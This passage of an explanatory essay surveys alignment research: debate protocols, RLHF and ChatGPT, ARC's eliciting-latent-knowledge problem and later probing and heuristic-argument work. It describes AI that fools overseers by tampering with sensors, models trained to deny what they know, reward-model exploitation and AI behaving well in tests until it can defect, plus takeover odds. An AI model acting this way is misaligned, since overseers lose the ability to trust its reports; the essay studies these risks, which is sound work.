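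Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras offered a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, says how likely each smaller claim is to be true, without having to find the mistake. If it gives each of a hundred independent steps a 99% chance of being true, the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being sound. To win, the prover must show that a particular estimate is wrong, which it cannot do without knowing where the mistake is.

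The same arithmetic could defeat an honest prover whose argument needs all hundred steps to be certain. The result therefore assumes that true claims have stable arguments, whose conclusions do not change much when the probabilities of the steps change slightly. Arguments with several independent lines of evidence are often stable, but long mathematical proofs often are not. Ngo acknowledges that debate is the only approach to scalable oversight with substantive theoretical results, though none he has seen strikes him as a significant insight.

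Experiments with language models have been moderately encouraging. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had judges answer questions about stories they could not read. Following a debate between two models that had read the story raised accuracy from 60% to 88% for human judges and from 48% to 76% for judges that were weaker models. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and colleagues measured how often oversight succeeds as the AI becomes more capable than its overseer. At a gap of 400 Elo points, at which the stronger side would normally win about ten contests in eleven, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate but only 10% of the time when the overseer had to find a backdoor hidden in code. Oversight that fails half the time at that gap is a poor safeguard against a superintelligence, though each generation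 of AI could help to supervise one only slightly stronger.

### RLHF and the road to ChatGPT

Amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling all require an AI to learn from human judgements, which are slow and expensive to collect. When Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training on them was impractical. He had been writing about the idea since 2015, before he described HCH, and he saw RLHF as the basic version that the more ambitious methods would improve on. Christiano (2023) says in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* that he considered starting with simulated feedback, but Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him to use real people from the start.

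In the 2017 paper by Christiano, Leike, Amodei and others, people watched pairs of short video clips of a program at work and chose the better one. The researchers used the choices to train a reward model, a second program that predicts which behaviour people will prefer. It gives each clip a score, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted probability that a person will prefer the first:

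P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A one-point difference in score means a 73% chance that a person will prefer the higher-scoring option, and a two-point difference means 88%. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the original program to earn high scores. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which is hard to define with a formula, from about 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour.

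Christiano hoped to move on to language models in the first half of 2018 and build a prototype of amplification by the end of that year. Both took about two and a half times as long as he had hoped. Irving led the first large project on language models, which finished in 2019. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team. Filan says Christiano eventually ran OpenAI's language model alignment team. The group also tried an approach closer to amplification, in which a model summarised short passages of a book and then summarised the summaries. The results matched human summaries for only about 5% of books. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theory, and Leike replaced him.

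The team's work led to InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that follows instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers used supervised training to teach the model to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to raise the scores the reward model gave to the language model's answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the supervised version. The penalty matters because the reward model only approximates the contractors' preferences, and a language model trained too hard against it learns to exploit its mistakes.

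ChatGPT followed in November 2022. It used ideas and techniques from InstructGPT, but as Ngo understands it, much of its code came from WebGPT, a web-browsing model developed by John Schulman's team at OpenAI. A researcher on that team described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web".

### Did RLHF do more harm than good?

Ngo argues that the theories, whatever their merits, soon became separate from the engineering. He sees very little difference between OpenAI's papers on RLHF and the work someone would have done to make AI as powerful as possible. Christiano, Irving and Leike had justified RLHF as a first step towards scalable oversight, but Ngo says the next step essentially never came. Instead, companies such as Anthropic handed more and more of the supervision to AI. But research on debate continued, as the 2025 papers show, so his criticism applies better to what companies did with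 the ideas than to the theory.

Christiano still defended the work in his 2023 post, arguing that researchers learn more about where RLHF fails by building it than by speculating, and that other people would soon have developed it anyway. He thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it by supervised learning on good dialogues. He attributed its success more to the convenient chat interface and to how badly people had underestimated existing models than to RLHF.

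Ngo's main evidence against this is a finding from the InstructGPT research that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to those of one with 175 billion. He misreads the finding when he says that the larger model had received supervised training. Ouyang and colleagues compared the smaller model with ordinary GPT-3, which had no such training, and they got the same result when they gave GPT-3 examples in its prompt. The chart Ngo cites uses the supervised model as its baseline, but the comparison in its caption is also with ordinary GPT-3.

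Comparing RLHF with supervised training on models of the same size is a fairer test of Christiano's claim. People preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to its supervised counterpart 73.4% of the time. RLHF therefore made a real difference, though a much smaller one than Ngo's hundredfold figure would lead us to expect. More or better training examples might have narrowed the gap. We also can't tell from these preferences how many people would have used ChatGPT without RLHF.

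In a footnote, Ngo reports another caveat from Barnes, who thinks the result is probably overfit because the model had learned to please the same contractors who judged it. Ouyang and colleagues checked for this with a separate group who had produced none of the training data, and this group also preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The model is therefore unlikely to have learned only the tastes of particular people. But the second group came from the same suppliers and were not the customers who had written the prompts, so both groups may have valued things that customers did not. Ngo first wrote that Barnes's point did not change his argument much, but later conceded in the comments that overfitting could bring the hundredfold figure "a long way down".

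Christiano's critics, Ngo among them, also pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which produced hostile and erratic replies in early 2023. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that Sydney showed how poor a product was without RLHF, though his account of how Microsoft had trained it relied on an outsider's guess. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI as $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano replied that this was 2–5% of what Habryka thought the world was spending, and that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. Christiano guessed that his own work from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

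Christiano also argued that avoiding RLHF would have created an overhang, in which progress is delayed and then comes suddenly. People would have underestimated AI for longer, then invested faster once they realised their mistake. He expected most useful safety research to happen when AI was close to being dangerous, so he wanted progress to be slower at that stage even if it started earlier. Ngo replies that progress compounds, and that safety researchers used the same argument to excuse speeding up almost everything. Christiano's argument only works if something else, such as the supply of chips, limits progress later. If AI can rapidly improve its own software, as Christiano now thinks it might, the supply of chips may not limit progress enough. One commenter defended Christiano on this point, arguing that even this self-improvement would be slower with fewer chips.

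The question is hard to settle by counting weeks, and Ngo does not claim he can. His deeper complaint is that Christiano joined a company whose leaders were racing towards AGI, and that Christiano's reputation made their strategy look safer than it was. Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine* lists Christiano among those who favoured aggressively scaling up GPT-2. Christiano told Ngo that he did not support this, and Ngo understands that he opposed it inside OpenAI. But Ngo could find no public criticism of the company from Christiano's time there. Ngo's criticism of that silence is fair, though it is not evidence that RLHF itself was a mistake.

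Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, defended the order in which Christiano worked. If researchers had tried debate without first trying RLHF, he argued, they could not have told whether any benefit came from debate or from human feedback alone. He accepted that alignment research makes AI more profitable, but thought Ngo had not weighed that against the benefits. When another commenter told Ngo that Yudkowsky had praised OpenAI's work on RLHF, Ngo said this might move him towards thinking the work had been "a reasonable bet at the time". Yudkowsky had actually praised one paper, on summarisation, because its researchers had expected the method to break down under too much optimisation and had measured when it did.

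### The argument in November 2026

The same disagreement now extends to all prosaic alignment work, by which most participants mean practical work on current models. *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (Halberstadt, 24 November 2026) set out the two positions. Critics say that the methods probably won't work on superintelligence, and that companies need them before they can release a model, so the research speeds companies up without making anyone safer. They add that it may prevent a minor disaster that would have persuaded people to stop. Supporters say that the research teaches us about alignment and should make it safe to use AI a generation or two more advanced, which can then help with the rest.

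Halberstadt argued that none of this is a reason to refuse an alignment job at a leading company, because someone equally talented but less worried about extinction would take it. A commenter replied that this could equally be a reason to turn the job down, because if a replacement would do the work just as well, a worried researcher is more useful at an independent organisation that can't easily find such people. Halberstadt answered that the replacement would choose different problems, such as getting the next model ready for release, and that anyone with a good independent research post should keep it.

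Five days later, in his post supporting prosaic alignment, Halberstadt rejected the idea that companies would slow down if they could not align their models. He expected them to use quick fixes that seemed to work and then failed disastrously in unfamiliar situations. Ashe Vazquez Nuñez asked whether his argument would change if today's prosaic alignment research already consisted of such fixes. He replied that it would change only if the quality of the techniques made no difference at all, which he thought was plainly false. He said he would support the work even if it only raised reliability from 90% to 99%.

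## What is eliciting latent knowledge, and what research grew from it?

Debate and amplification help people judge an AI's work by breaking it into parts they can check. After founding ARC, Christiano turned to cases where that would not be enough, because the AI has learned things about the world that no person understands. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train such an AI to report what it knows. At the time, Ajeya Cotra worked at the funder Open Philanthropy and Mark Xu worked at ARC.

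"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of an AI that guards a diamond. The AI runs a vault full of devices too complicated for the owner to operate. It is built around a predictor, a model that takes a possible plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show if the AI carries it out. The AI chooses a plan whose predicted video people would rate highly.

Some plans produce a good video without keeping the diamond safe. For example, a thief might put a screen showing a film of the diamond in front of the camera. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must in some sense have worked out that the screen would be there, and this is its latent knowledge. The owner could install more cameras, but might have to keep adding them, because the AI searches for plans that look good on all of them. It would be better if the owner could ask whether the diamond was still there and get a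 true answer.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

Developers would add a reporter, a model that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language. They would train it on cases where people are sure what happened. Christiano and colleagues described two reporters this training might produce. The direct translator translates the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

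| What happens | Camera shows | Direct translator: is it there? | Human simulator: is it there? | Can people label it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | Diamond | No | Yes | No |

When people label a training case correctly, their beliefs match what happened, so the honest reporter and the human simulator give the same answer. They therefore get the same score on these cases, which gives no reason to expect training to produce the honest one. If the labellers make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it makes the same mistakes.

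### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues looked for a solution by playing a game. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a situation in which that training would produce a reporter that gives a clearly false answer even though the AI knows the right one. The situation only has to be possible, not likely.

One proposal is to stage thefts in which a trusted person hacks the camera, tries to fool other people, and then labels the case truthfully. Suppose the camera has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of, and the hacker uses number 9. An observer who checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 will think the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates this observer will make the same mistake, but the direct translator will answer correctly.

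The breaker responds with a reporter that simulates a much more thorough person, who checks all hundred weaknesses. It answers correctly about every staged theft. But if the AI later exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows, the reporter will still report that the diamond is safe.

The builder can then give people AI assistants to teach them what the AI knows. Christiano and colleagues assumed, for the sake of argument, that debate or amplification would make these assistants perfectly honest. Even so, ordinary training might find knowledge using far fewer resources than people and their assistants would need to find and explain it. For instance, a network that predicts how proteins fold may take far less computation to train than one that can also explain why. With the same resources, the AI would still know things that the best-informed people did not, and a reporter that simulated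 those people would pass every test. Christiano considered this kind of difficulty more severe than the known problems with debate and amplification.

Another approach is to favour the direct translator for its structure, for example by penalising complicated reporters. But the direct translator has to interpret the predictor, and if the predictor is large and strange enough, this is more complicated than simulating a human. The human simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning, but the size of that model depends only on the human.

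None of the proposals solved the problem. Christiano still gave perhaps a 50% chance that a solution that works in the worst case was possible, and a 25% chance that major progress within a year would change the outlook.

### The prize contest

In January and February 2022 ARC offered prizes for new proposals. To win, a proposal had to survive every counterexample that ARC had already listed. ARC received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, according to its *ELK prize results*.

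Sam Marks won $20,000 in the first round for proposing to require the reporter to be continuous. In a series of thefts, the screen might go up in front of the camera faster each time, until it goes up between two frames and nobody can see it move. The human simulator suddenly changes its answer at that point, although what happens in the vault is almost the same as in the previous theft, so developers could penalise sudden changes. ARC replied that the predictor might store its knowledge as something like sentences. Adding the word "not" barely changes a sentence but reverses its meaning, so an honest reporter would also have to change its answer suddenly.

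ARC found counterexamples to all the main families of proposals and said that most entrants had explored ideas it had already considered. But the contest brought new people to the problem. Jacob Hilton, another winner, is now ARC's vice-president of research.

Beth Barnes, who had run the debate experiments at OpenAI, shared a prize with Nate Thomas. She later led ARC Evals, a team that tested the abilities of leading AI models and then became a separate organisation called METR. David Matolcsi, who worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025, says the theory team and ARC Evals did completely separate work and shared an organisation only for convenience.

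### Searching for knowledge inside language models

Other researchers tried to find latent knowledge in real models. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues gave a language model pairs of contradictory statements, such as a question answered "yes" and the same question answered "no". They searched the model's internal activity for a direction that assigned the two statements probabilities adding up to one, with one clearly more likely than the other. The direction often identified the true statement, although the search used no labels showing which statements were true. But a person's beliefs are also fairly consistent, so a direction that tracked what people believe could pass the same test.

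The influence of ARC's report is clearest at the research group EleutherAI, whose project page credits Christiano and ARC with identifying the problem. For *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Alex Mallen, Nora Belrose and colleagues there trained "quirky" language models on 12 datasets to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and to answer correctly otherwise. They then trained simple probes to read the right answer from the models' internal activity. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, on a standard measure of how well scores separate true statements from false ones. It recovered 75% on questions harder than those used to train it.

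The second figure matters more for ELK, which requires honesty to carry over from easy questions to hard ones. But the experiment was easier than the diamond problem, because the researchers had taught the models when to be wrong and knew all the answers.

Burns later led work at OpenAI on weak-to-strong generalisation, published in December 2023. He and his colleagues trained a strong model on labels from a much weaker one. The weak model stood in for a human supervising a superhuman AI. The strong model usually did better than the weak model, but not as well as when it was trained on correct labels. A strong model that learned to copy the weak model's mistakes would be doing the same thing as the human simulator.

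More recent methods do better at finding hidden knowledge. *MechELK* (2026) finds the parts of a model that seem to carry a piece of knowledge, checks that they affect its behaviour, and adjusts them to bring the knowledge out. It identified latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's visible answer was wrong or evasive. Finding hidden knowledge may not require looking inside the model. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model, for example, wrote as if the user were a woman but denied knowing her gender. The methods that worked best in every test involved writing the first words of the model's reply and letting it continue.

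All these researchers could check the answers, which people could not do in the diamond example. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to get round this by training a model on judgements of varying quality, each labelled with its quality, and then asking for the judgement of an ideal evaluator. ARC had considered a similar idea during the contest, but objected that no ideal evaluator had produced any of the training data, so nobody could know what the model would do when asked to act like one.

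### ARC's heuristic arguments

ARC itself turned to explaining why a network behaves as it does. In 2022 it published a paper on the presumption of independence, which it described as central to its approach to ELK. In what ARC calls a heuristic argument, you estimate a quantity by treating things as unrelated until someone points out a connection.

Mathematicians use such arguments to estimate the number of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. If the two numbers' chances of being prime were unrelated, there would be about 6,250 pairs below a million. But the chances are connected in several ways. For instance, if one number is odd, so is the other. Allowing for these connections raises the estimate to about 8,250, close to the true count of 8,169. Unlike a proof, the estimate may change when somebody notices another connection.

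In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Christiano described how he and Xu hoped to use such arguments to protect the diamond. The arguments would explain that the camera nearly always shows the diamond during training because the diamond is in front of it. If the AI then proposed a plan for which the camera would show the diamond but this explanation did not hold, people should reject the plan, even if they did not know how the tampering worked. But ARC's Mike Winer wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that nobody had managed to turn this hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that it was mostly "on the back burner".

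ARC now concentrates on what it calls mechanistic estimates, which never assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. In Winer's example, each whole number up to 2^30, about a billion, scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds that 530 score +1 and 470 score −1, a total of +60. Ordinary sampling would put the average at 60/1,000, or 0.06. A mechanistic estimate starts from zero, because there is no reason yet to expect either score more often, and counts only the 60 points found, which gives 60/2^30, or about 0.00000006. This caution is useful with an AI that behaves well in every test but may be waiting for a chance to behave differently.

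ARC conjectures that for any type of network with random weights, a mechanistic method can do at least as well as sampling. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), Christiano and his colleagues proved a version of this for multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which each layer feeds the next. Estimating a network's average output to within ε by sampling takes about 1/ε² runs, and each run takes about *n*² operations if each layer has *n* units, for a total of about *n*²/ε². ARC's method takes about *n*/ε² operations, which is *n* times fewer. It starts from the known distribution of the inputs and uses the weights to calculate the statistics of each layer in turn, without running the network.

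They also tested the method on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units. In some cases it matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the operations, according to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*. It did even better on rare events. Sampling 10,000 inputs gives almost no information about an event that happens once in a million, but with similar computation ARC's method sometimes estimated such probabilities to within 30%. It often took longer to run than sampling because nobody had optimised the code for real hardware. AIcrowd, which is running a contest with ARC to improve the method, says it also breaks down as networks get deeper.

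The main unsolved problem is applying the method to trained networks, because it ignores the structure that training gives the weights. ARC hopes to record that structure as it appears during training rather than trying to recover it afterwards, since cryptographers believe a finished program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can tell how it works. ARC also needs a way to handle real-world data and a mathematical definition of good behaviour. Winer considers the definition the most neglected part of the plan.

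### Will the theory reach real AI?

A method can fail ARC's worst-case test and still work on every AI people build. An AI that answers easy questions honestly may also answer hard ones honestly. Or people may only need to align AI weak enough for debate to work, and that AI could solve the rest of the problem. Christiano and colleagues replied that a method that works on human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, leaving little time to find another. They also thought the strict test made research faster, because they could reject an idea without building anything.

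Christiano later guessed, in *Returning to ARC* (2026), that existing methods had a 20–30% chance of breaking down before AI became broadly superhuman. By that estimate, ARC's work is probably unnecessary in principle, and he presents it as a backup plan. He accepts that people could push existing methods much further, and calls this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made the opposite choice in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), giving up ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks in favour of problems where it could measure progress.

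Matolcsi doubts that the theory can work at all. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he pointed out that some of a network's behaviour has no explanation inside the network. A language model writes "Obama" after "Barack" because "Obama" follows "Barack" in its training data, and ARC would have to accept that as a brute fact. But if ARC also accepted "the model behaves well when asked to" as a brute fact, it would fail to detect a model that was only pretending. Matolcsi saw no good way to decide which facts ARC should accept without explanation. ARC took the criticism seriously, and Hilton recommended the posts on ARC's website.

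Christiano says ARC no longer needs a line, because it will prefer the simplest set of facts about the data that implies the network's behaviour. "Obama follows Barack" is a simple fact, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so ARC would have to derive it from simpler facts. He now expects to explain everything within a purely computational system, such as a chess program playing a known opponent. This position is clearer than ARC's in 2025, but nobody can test it until ARC can explain a trained network. In a reply to comments on his 2026 post, ARC admitted that it cannot yet do this "even for the simplest networks".

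Christiano thinks it very likely that every network's behaviour has an explanation, but less than 50% likely that finding one is about as easy as training the network. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He estimates that its work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. He thinks that if the approach is going to fail, ARC has a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.
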